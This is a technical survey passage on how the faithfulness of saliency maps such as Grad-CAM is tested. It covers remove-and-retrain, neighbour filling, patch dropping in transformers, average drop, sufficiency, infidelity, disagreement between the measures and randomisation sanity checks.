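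Their own check on artificial data illustrates the difference. They fitted a linear model to generated examples with 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label, then removed features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features had gone and the informative ones began to disappear. But all 16 features also shared noise, and a least-squares model generally gives weight to the uninformative ones to cancel it, so removing them disrupts the cancellation. The original model did depend on these features, although a retrained one could maintain its accuracy without them. ROAR therefore measures where the data hold information, whereas a saliency map is supposed to show what a particular network used.

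ROAR also gives a single accuracy for a method on a whole dataset, so it cannot test the map of one X-ray. And it takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues used 540 altered datasets, including those for keeping pixels, and trained five networks on each.

### How the shape of the holes gives away the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. Suppose a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, which the tester then greys out. The retrained network can answer from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

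They write this in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask of removed pixels and *x′* the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side determines the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants. *I*(*M*;*C*) is the information the mask gives about the class, and the last term subtracts the part of it that the altered image doesn't show. If every hole has the same recognisable colour, the mask can be read from the image, so the last term is zero and the full leak, *I*(*M*;*C*), is added to the left side.

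Rong and colleagues found that the leak was large. They trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks derived from saliency maps, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the photographs. The leak probably helps to explain why gradients did worse than a random order in ROAR, because random masks contain no information about the class.

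#### Filling from the neighbours

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If a neighbour is also missing, its value is unknown too, so the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact match to the weighted average.

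Rong and colleagues tested eight methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. They ranked the methods once by removing the most salient pixels first and once by removing the least salient first. After retraining, the two rankings were unrelated when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels (correlation −0.01), but had a correlation of 0.61 with neighbour filling. Neighbour filling also made the rankings with and without retraining agree well, raising their correlation from 0.15 to 0.84 for most-salient-first removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for least-salient-first. Rong and colleagues concluded that testers can skip retraining. Doing so cut the run time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

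Their accuracies for one of the methods, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, show how much of the strangeness remained when they removed the most salient pixels first:

| Pixels removed | Mean colour, original network | Mean colour, retrained | Neighbour filling, original network | Neighbour filling, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.1% | 74.9% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| 50% | 14.7% | 75.0% | 45.6% | 67.5% |
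| 90% | 10.9% | 65.2% | 24.6% | 60.4% |

With 10% of the pixels removed, neighbour filling cut the accuracy gap between the original and the retrained network from 31 points to 2. At 50% the gap was still 22 points, so much of the fall in the original network's accuracy came from the unfamiliar input. The early part of a ROAD curve is therefore more reliable than the rest. Rong and colleagues found agreement only between rankings of methods, which doesn't make the height of the curve a measure of lost evidence.

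ROAD was less convincing on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs. ROAD is meant to be used without retraining, but in that setting neighbour filling slightly reduced the agreement between the two removal orders. It improved the agreement when the model was retrained. The method also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that it therefore applies only to images.

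Rong and colleagues also tried inpainting with a generative network. It hid the holes best, but it gave a dog new markings, produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing, and needed substantial training of its own. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input instead of retraining the model, and compares the effect with that of deleting the same number of items at random. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes replacement noise separately for each image to keep it close to the training data. In its deletion and insertion tests, occlusion maps did better over roughly the first 20% of pixels, while the paper's own masks did better after that and over the whole curve. The noise came from the same procedure that the paper uses for its masks, which may have favoured those masks.

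### The advantage of smooth maps

Grad-CAM highlights connected regions, which gives it an advantage over pixel-by-pixel methods that neither retraining nor neighbour filling removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on the bird photographs of CUB-200 with two kinds of random mask. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half the image gone, the retrained network's accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. ROAR counts lower accuracy as a sign of a better explanation, so the rectangle scores much better, even though neither mask used any information about the network.

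Because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, a network can largely reconstruct a scattered pixel from those around it, but it can't reconstruct a bird's head from the surrounding sky. ROAD does this reconstruction before the network receives the image, so it should undo scattered deletions almost completely but hardly undo large ones.

Song and colleagues then blurred saliency maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the mean ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. A filter that spreads each local maximum over its surroundings did almost as well, improving 74 and 76 comparisons respectively. Across methods, a measure of mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Song and colleagues therefore argue that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence of a more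 informative map.

Their argument overlooks that blurring, though it can't add information, can suppress noise and make the information already in the map clearer, as averaging several noisy measurements does. Some of the improvement in the 81 comparisons may therefore be real. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no information to make clearer.

Grad-CAM was the exception in these experiments. Blurring had no consistent effect on it, since its maps are enlarged from a coarse grid and already have the smoothness that blurring gives other maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR on CIFAR-10 than the paper's own, more detailed method, and suggested smoothness as the likely cause. Smoothing the more detailed maps removed the difference. A random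 order of single pixels is therefore too easy a control for Grad-CAM.

### Dropping patches from a transformer

Vision transformers allow patches to be removed without replacement values. Each token encodes its patch's position, and the attention layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues delete a patch by dropping its token. The remaining tokens keep their original position encodings.

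One experiment compared ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with ResNet-50. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, the ResNet's answers were largely unrelated to its original ones. The transformer, with the tokens for the removed patches dropped instead, more often kept its answer, and when it changed, it usually moved to a related class. Part of this difference is due to the architecture, because the transformer also showed much less bias than the ResNet when patches were blacked out, though more than when their tokens were dropped.

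Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for the ResNet with eight different replacement colours, and the top regions agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. For both the ResNet and the transformer, they then removed the top regions according to four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, removing regions by any of the four maps changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the network's own map from a random one. On the transformer, removing regions by its own map changed the prediction fastest, followed by the map from the other transformer, while using the ResNet's map or the random one had little effect.

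Dropping tokens is still unusual for a transformer trained only on full sets of patches. To check whether this matters, Jain and colleagues trained another transformer with half the patches missing at random, and it behaved much like the original. The same training greatly changed the ResNet and fixed its test, so that the ResNet's own map did best. Unlike ROAR, this kind of retraining removes patches at random, so the gaps reveal nothing about the class, and one retrained network can be used to test every saliency method. Hesse and colleagues similarly trained their ResNet-50 on images with one patch missing. But the retrained ResNet is again a different network from the one in use, while dropping tokens tests the original transformer directly.

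### Four replacements on breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues (2026) show how much the replacement value can matter in medical imaging. They used 1,022 single-breast scans from a public challenge dataset, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. Their classifier runs a vision transformer on each slice of the scan and combines the slices with another transformer.

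They tested seven saliency methods. Last-layer attention shows the final layer's attention weights, and attention rollout multiplies the weights across all layers. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients in different ways. The other two were Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

The deletion test used four replacements. "Black" and "white" were values ten standard deviations below and above the mean, both outside the range of the test images. "Minimum intensity" was the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking blocks the transformer's attention to the removed patches, so they take no part in the calculation. It has much the same purpose as dropping tokens. The test removed patches in steps of 5% and averaged the area under the confidence curve over the three classes. The table gives the results for the methods that produce a separate map for each class.

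| Ranking | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, Grad-CAM's area was 0.347 and the random order's was 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. Under attention masking, the areas were 0.336 and 0.512. A researcher who tried only black masking would have concluded that Grad-CAM was almost uninformative about this model. Grad-CAM's area hardly changed across the four columns, but the random order's area rose with less disruptive replacements because the model could then withstand the loss of random patches.

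All the areas in the black-masking column lie between 0.346 and 0.358. A model that gave the same output for every image would score exactly one-third when averaged over the three classes, because the three probabilities add up to one. The model's output must therefore have become nearly independent of the scan after very few patches were removed, and from then on the order of removal hardly mattered.

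The methods performed much like random masking when the removed pixels were replaced with black. Poolpol and colleagues write that this was true of fixed-intensity replacement generally, but Grad-CAM clearly differed from random masking when the replacement was white or the minimum intensity. The failure is therefore specific to an extreme value that no scan contains, and doesn't count against dark replacements in general. The paper also concludes that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The two best methods did change order, but the change was smaller than the uncertainty. HiResCAM changed more, from slightly worse than random with black to clearly better with the other replacements.

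#### Maps for one class and maps for all

Last-layer attention and attention rollout give the same map for every class, so comparing them with Grad-CAM is unfair if the test measures confidence in one class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made versions of the gradient methods that average the maps over the three classes. They used absolute gradients so that evidence for one class would not cancel evidence against another.

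Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 for a random order. Last-layer attention scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. The researchers suggest that class-specific methods owe part of their advantage to knowing which class to explain. This knowledge seems to account for most of Grad-CAM's advantage, although switching to absolute gradients also changes the method in another way, which may have contributed to the increase. HiResCAM's deletion area hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421.

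The study covers one task and one architecture, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a faithful map should reflect a weak model as well as a strong one, but the ranking of methods may differ for a model that relies on clearer evidence. The 116 test scans are also too few to rank Grad-CAM against gradient attention rollout.

### Removing pixels in both orders

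Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, address the same disagreement between replacement values, which they describe as ranging from the mean colour to inpainting with diffusion models. They observe that the choice of whether to remove the most or the least influential pixels first makes the disagreement worse, and they propose combining the two orders by subtracting the area under the most-influential-first curve from the area under the least-influential-first curve.

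Subtraction helps because part of the strangeness cancels. Suppose that removing *k* pixels lowers the output by an amount $s_k$ just because *k* pixels are missing, whichever they are. If $e_k$ is the output that the remaining evidence would otherwise support, the difference at step *k* is

$$(e_k^{\text{least}}-s_k)-(e_k^{\text{most}}-s_k)=e_k^{\text{least}}-e_k^{\text{most}}$$

With a single replacement value, the combined score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a random order again averages zero. For attention masking in the breast MRI study, the score is 0.301 for Grad-CAM (0.637 − 0.336), 0.285 for gradient attention rollout, 0.166 for HiResCAM and −0.007 for the random order.

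The cancellation fails if the strangeness depends on the shape of the holes as well as their number, as it did for Song and colleagues' rectangles. Subtraction also cannot recover a difference that the replacement has already destroyed. If the output collapses after the first few patches are replaced, in either order, as it apparently did with the black patches on breast MRI, every map scores close to zero.

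For transformers, masking attention or dropping tokens is the best-supported choice so far. For convolutional networks, no replacement fully avoids the problem, so it is better to test at least two, such as neighbour filling and the mean colour, and to compare Grad-CAM's map each time with a similarly shaped map that is unrelated to the network's decision, such as Grad-CAM's map for a different image. If removing the regions marked by the unrelated map lowers the output just as fast, the result is not evidence for the original map.

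## What do other perturbation measures test, and do they agree?

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of a map's scores. Other measures keep or hide one chosen part of the image, or check whether the scores predict how far the output will fall. *DeepFaith* (2025) divides faithfulness measures into those that test the order of the scores and those that test their values. This matters for Grad-CAM because rescaling its map for display leaves the values without a unit.

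### Average drop and average increase

These two measures come from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), the paper that introduced the saliency method of that name. The tester multiplies the image by its saliency map, so that pixels scored 1 keep their brightness and pixels scored 0 turn black, and runs the network on the result. If $Y_i$ is the network's confidence in the class for the complete image *i*, and $O_i$ its confidence for the masked one, then over *N* images

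$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}$$

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%. Average increase is the percentage of images for which $O_i$ is greater than $Y_i$. A low average drop supports the claim that the highlighted parts are enough to produce the network's answer. A high average increase suggests that the rest of the image was lowering the network's confidence.

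The two measures can disagree. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on both, with a lower average drop (36.8% against 46.6%) and a higher average increase (17.1% against 13.4%). On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the lower average drop (19.5% against 28.5%), but Grad-CAM had the higher average increase (21.4% against 19.0%). The paper presents both results as support for Grad-CAM++.

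Neither measure penalises a map for highlighting too much. A map with a score of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its average drop is zero. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed this with Fake-CAM, a map that scores one pixel 0 and every other pixel 1. In one comparison, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.5%, while Grad-CAM had 66.4% and 5.9%. Fake-CAM's average increase is high because the measure counts any rise in confidence, however small, and blacking out one pixel raises confidence almost as often as it lowers it.

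Part of Grad-CAM++'s lead may have the same cause. According to the Grad-CAM++ paper, Grad-CAM's maps are generally dimmer over the object, so multiplying the image by them darkens the object more. *Abs-CAM* (Zeng, Yan and colleagues, 2022) also tested VGG-16 on ImageNet, but used the top half of each map's pixels as the mask, so every map kept the same area. Grad-CAM++'s lead in average drop then shrank from almost 10 points to 0.7 (40.8% against 41.5%), which could be chance with only 500 images. In the same study, the deletion and insertion measures favoured Grad-CAM instead, with a deletion area of 0.111 against 0.118 and an insertion area of 0.463 against 0.448.

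Some researchers combine average drop with measures that penalise large maps. One of these combinations, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of three numbers: one minus the average drop (as a fraction), one minus the map's average value, and the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked image. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, showed that a map can score well on ADCC even if it gives nearly every pixel 0.5, whatever the image. Because this map never changes, its correlation with the new map is perfect, and networks often still recognise a photograph at half brightness. If the confidence falls by 20%, for example, ADCC is 3/(1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.8) = 0.71. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, the map scored about as well as real ones on both average drop and ADCC. It scored low on ROAD, which Domeniconi and colleagues computed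 as the difference between the two removal orders.

They then compared the measures on two collections of artificial images, with a reference score for each map. Average drop correlated least with the reference scores on both collections. ARCC, their version of ADCC with ROAD in place of average drop, did best on their own images, while ROAD alone did about as well on the other collection. ARCC had an advantage on their own images, which often contain very small shapes, because it gives higher scores to maps that highlight a small area. The evidence against average drop is stronger than the evidence for ARCC because it doesn't depend on this advantage. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out both average drop and average increase in 2026, citing a flaw that Zhang and colleagues had identified in 2024.

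### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness require the tester to select a definite region *R*, usually the pixels with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both in 2020 for language models, where *R* is a set of words. Write $x_R$ for the image with only *R* visible and $x_{\setminus R}$ for the image with *R* hidden. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}(R)=f(x)-f(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})$$

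A saliency map does well if its sufficiency value is low, meaning that the region alone nearly preserves the output, and its comprehensiveness value is high, meaning that the output falls without the region. Average drop is essentially sufficiency with a soft mask, expressed as a percentage of the original output.

Suppose a network responds to three regions as follows.

| Visible regions | Output |
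|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.9 |
| b and c (a hidden) | 0.8 |
| a and c (b hidden) | 0.5 |
| a and b (c hidden) | 0.8 |
| a only | 0.5 |
| b only | 0.3 |
| c only | 0.2 |
| None | 0 |

One saliency map ranks region a first and another ranks region b first. Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when only the top region is kept, so a smaller drop is better. Region a is better on this measure, with a drop of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, against 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for b. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the top region is removed, so a larger drop is better. Here b is better, with a drop of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, against 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for a. Both results are correct, because a is the best evidence by itself, but b and c together can almost replace it, whereas a and c can't replace b.

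This reversal can happen only if the regions interact. If their effects added up, the output with only one region shown would equal the drop in output when that region was hidden, and the two measures would always rank single regions in the same order.

Englebert and colleagues combined both ideas in one version of their saliency method. It weights each feature map by the output when only the map's active area is visible, plus the drop in output when that area is hidden. For the three-region network, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 for a and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 for b. The sum ranks b above a, but it gives equal weight to being enough and being needed, which is an assumption.

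Both measures also usually improve as the region grows. If *R* is the whole image, sufficiency is 0, the ideal score, and comprehensiveness is the full drop caused by hiding everything. Comparisons between maps are therefore fair only if the regions are the same size. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which makes comprehensiveness similar to a deletion test and sufficiency similar to an insertion test.

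### Can the scores predict the fall in output?

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a saliency map $\phi$ as a forecast. They subtract a random change *I* from the image, multiply each pixel's change by its score, and add up the products to get the predicted fall in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

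Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a stricter condition called sensitivity-*n*. For every set *S* of *n* features, the scores must add up exactly to the fall in output when the tester removes the set:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})$$

They proved that the methods they compared satisfy this for every *n* only if the network behaves linearly, in which case all the methods give the same map. Since exact equality is so rare, they measured how well the two sides correlate over different sets. Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, is almost the same calculation. It takes random sets of a fixed size and computes

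$$\mathrm{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Multiplying a map by ten leaves this correlation unchanged but can greatly change the map's infidelity. Infidelity is therefore a poor test of a Grad-CAM map rescaled for display, unless the tester first finds the scale that minimizes it. Buono and colleagues found lower infidelity for HiResCAM than for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, but this difference may partly reflect the size of the numbers in the two maps.

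The result also depends on how much of the image the tester removes at once. In the three-region network, map A scores the regions 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, and map B scores them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. When each region is either fully visible or fully hidden, the predicted fall is the sum of the hidden regions' scores.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of the top region (low is good) | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
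| Comprehensiveness of the top region (high is good) | 0.1 | 0.4 | B |
| Infidelity, hiding one region (low is good) | 0.05 | 0 | B |
| Infidelity, hiding two regions (low is good) | 0 | 0.07 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation, hiding one region (high is good) | −0.19 | 1 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation, hiding two regions (high is good) | 1 | −0.19 | A |

Each score in map B is the exact drop in output when that region alone is hidden. In map A, the scores of any two regions add up to the drop when both are hidden. For example, hiding b and c lowers the output by 0.4, and their scores in map A are 0.25 and 0.15. No map can match both the single-region drops and the pair drops, because the single-region drops fix all the scores, and those scores add up to the wrong totals for pairs.

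Yeh and colleagues proved similarly that, for infidelity in general, the best possible map depends on the changes the tester makes. If the changes are tiny and affect one pixel at a time, the best map is the input gradient. If each change sets one pixel to zero, the best map multiplied by the pixel values is the occlusion map. If each change sets a random set of pixels to zero, with sets weighted in a certain way by size, the same multiplication gives the Shapley values. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. In an experiment that checked this, SHAP had the lowest infidelity when the changes followed SHAP's own scheme.

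When random squares were removed from ImageNet images, guided backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, better than the 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for gradients. In the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues, guided backpropagation did worse than a random ordering of pixels once half of them were removed. The two tests used different networks and differed in other details, but a good infidelity score doesn't guarantee a good result on another test.

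Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against people's judgement. They made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the image and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from saliency maps which half a network used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, but close to the 50% expected from guessing with gradients (47%), smoothed gradients (50%) and integrated gradients (53%). Yeh and colleagues had defined infidelity for this map by removing either the left or the right half, the same two options people chose between. The experiment shows that infidelity works well when the tester already knows which parts to compare.

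### Agreement on single images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used statistics from psychological testing to test how consistent such measures are. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: input gradients, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. They used an edge filter, which ignores the network, as a control.

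They scored each map in three ways. The first two were the average fall in output (AOPC) over 100 single-pixel removals, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. The third was the correlation, across 100 random pixels, between a pixel's score and the change in output when only that pixel changes. They ran every test twice, replacing pixels with the mean colour and then with random colours.

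To measure consistency, they treated each image as a judge that ranks the methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for removing the most relevant pixels first and replacing them with the mean colour. It fell to 0.37 without the edge filter, which did badly on most images. With random colours instead of the mean colour, these values were 0.22 and 0.13. For the single-pixel correlation, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

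The measures thus ranked the poor control low more consistently than they ordered the four real methods. The most faithful method may differ from image to image, so a low alpha doesn't prove that a measure is faulty. But it does mean that a method's good average score is weak evidence that its map will be the best one for any given image.

Different measures also scored the same maps inconsistently. Across images, the single-pixel correlation and the AOPC for most-relevant-first removal had a rank correlation of 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Even with the same removal order, scores from the two replacement values correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

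Correlations between the scores from the two removal orders ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but these figures are hard to interpret. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first but bad when the least relevant are, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing one of the scores. If they didn't, the 0.77 for SHAP means that the network tended to lose confidence quickly on the same images in both orders. The correlation would then reflect how fragile the network's answer was, rather than agreement about the map.

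Their clearest case of disagreement is in the average scores. With the mean colour, gradient times input was the best method when the most relevant pixels went first and the worst when the least relevant did. In the second test, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best. Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons:

- The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to patches of even colour. Replacing such patches with the mean removes little information, so the output holds up well.
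- Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative scores, and the test removes the most negative pixels first. The network may depend on those pixels more than on pixels with scores near zero.

The second reason can't apply to Grad-CAM, because its ReLU leaves no negative scores. Tomsett and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, and they present their results as an example of what can go wrong rather than a general finding about the measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further, stating that the best method on one measure is often the worst on another. Results from one network and four methods can show that this happens, but not how often. The paper's advice to report several measures, along with their disagreements, is sound however often it happens.

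### Agreement on whole datasets

A much larger comparison found more agreement. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, applied 13 saliency methods and 17 measures to four models that process documents such as forms, receipts and letters. Two of the models take only text, one also takes the layout, and one takes the image of the page as well. On eight datasets, the following measures ranked the methods in much the same order:

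- AOPC
- the area between the curves for the two removal orders
- sufficiency
- faithfulness correlation
- a correlation based on removing features in order of their scores

Sensitivity-*n* agreed moderately with these, at about 0.5 to 0.65. The ranking by faithfulness correlation changed little whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the features were hidden, so reversals like the one in the three-region example were either rare or cancelled out on average.

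Two measures did not correlate with the rest. Monotonicity is an all-or-nothing test of whether the output changes steadily as features change in order of importance. It was usually 0, because a little noise anywhere in the curve makes it fail. Saifullah and colleagues computed infidelity by adding noise directly to the inputs, and it was almost identical for all the methods except those based on attention. They judged both measures unsuitable for these models.

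Several factors probably explain why this study found more agreement than Tomsett and colleagues did. It compared the methods' average results over whole datasets, which smooths out differences between single images. It also removed whole words and image patches, whose effect on the output is easier to measure than that of one pixel. Less reassuringly, nearly all the measures used the same feature groups and replacement values, so any distortion from those choices would affect them alike.

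The shared settings also helped occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues found to be the most faithful method overall. Occlusion makes its maps by replacing parts of the input with the same values that the measures use. Given what Yeh and colleagues proved about infidelity, we should expect a method that resembles the test to do well on it.

This agreement means that faithfulness correlation can probably replace AOPC for ranking methods over a whole dataset, and it is much faster. On document classification, measures that remove features in order, such as AOPC, took about 3.1 seconds per explanation, while those that use random sets, such as faithfulness correlation, took 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. The study doesn't support making this substitution for a single image.

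### Unreliable measures or different claims?

Some researchers respond to the disagreement by treating the measures as unreliable. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some of them "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Englebert and colleagues consider visual inspection of the maps the best way to compare methods, and warn against replacing it with measures such as deletion and insertion. But visual inspection tests a map's plausibility, so relying on it leaves faithfulness unmeasured.

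Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain the disagreement between measures differently. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but the same set of scores can be read as several different claims. A bright region may mean that the output depended on it, that it was enough to produce the output, or that it contributed a certain amount. Faithfulness is therefore incompletely specified, and each measure completes the definition differently. The paper describes a measure by which altered inputs it compares with the original, what response it counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results.

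| Measure | Altered images | Response in the map's favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Top region hidden | Large fall | Single comparison |
| AOPC | More and more hidden, most salient first | Large fall | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the top region visible | Small fall | Single comparison |
| Insertion area | More and more restored, most salient first | High output | Weighted average |
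| Infidelity | Random changes | Fall close to the predicted one | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size hidden | Larger falls for sets with higher total scores | Correlation |

There is a proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. In one example, three sets of scores explain the same output of a model with four features. A different set does best on each measure, and the set with perfect infidelity does worst on the other two.

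Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, test different claims, or try to measure the same thing and make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures they examined differ mainly in the claims they test. This is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because their rankings differ in the three-region example even though every number is exactly right.

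It explains less of the experimental evidence. Tomsett and colleagues changed only the replacement colour, so the measure still tested the same claim about the order of the pixels, but the ranking of methods changed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to the replacement value. Monotonicity failed on the document models because of noise, whatever claim it was meant to test. These cases look like measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or part of the measurement, and for images it can be either. Replacing a shadow on an X-ray with healthy tissue tests the definite claim that the diagnosis would change if the lung were healthy, whereas few people want to know how the network would respond to a black square in the same place.

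Testing a network in which the effects of regions add together could help separate the two explanations. In such a network, sufficiency and comprehensiveness must agree about single regions, so any disagreement would have to come from measurement error, such as the effect of the replacement pixels on the network.

### Does the framework help a user choose?

Shanklin and colleagues applied their framework to the notices in which American lenders must give people the main reasons for refusing them credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values, which compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. Under the framework, the reference should fairly clearly be close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show the applicant where it fell short. The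 example in the bank's paper used a much stronger profile.

The framework has no settled way to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail where either of two factors is enough for the full penalty, just as occlusion fails when either of two boats is enough. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule and conclude that the lender has to justify its choice.

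The framework helps narrow the choice of measure for a Grad-CAM map. A radiologist who wants to know whether a diagnosis depended on a marked shadow needs to measure comprehensiveness. A developer who suspects that a copyright tag is enough to produce the answer "horse" needs to measure sufficiency. Infidelity is unsuitable for either purpose if the map's values have no unit. The framework also settles whether to record confidence in the predicted class or the correct one, a choice that Poolpol and colleagues list as affecting such tests. The test has to record confidence in the class the map explains, even if the network's answer is wrong.

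But the framework does not exclude bad measures. Average drop fits it because the altered image is the original multiplied by the map, a small drop in the model's confidence counts in the map's favour, and the results are easy to combine. Yet a map that highlights everything gets a nearly perfect score. A user therefore has to test even a measure that suits the claim on maps that ought to fail, such as a uniform map, a random one and the Grad-CAM map of another image, before relying on it.

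## Does the saliency map depend on what the network has learned?

A randomisation test alters the network and keeps the image the same, unlike deletion curves and the other perturbation measures, which alter the image. The tester replaces learned weights with random ones, or trains the network on meaningless labels, and checks whether the saliency map changes. A network with random weights can't distinguish a boat from a horse, so if its map for "boat" looks the same as the trained network's, the map holds no information about what the network learned.

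### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed three versions of the test:

- **Cascading randomisation** starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works back towards the image, replacing the weights of one layer after another. The tester makes a new map after each step, until nothing learned is left.
- **Independent randomisation** replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the rest as they were.
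- **Data randomisation** shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them until it gets more than 95% of the training images "right". The network can only memorise such labels, so on new images it does no better than chance.

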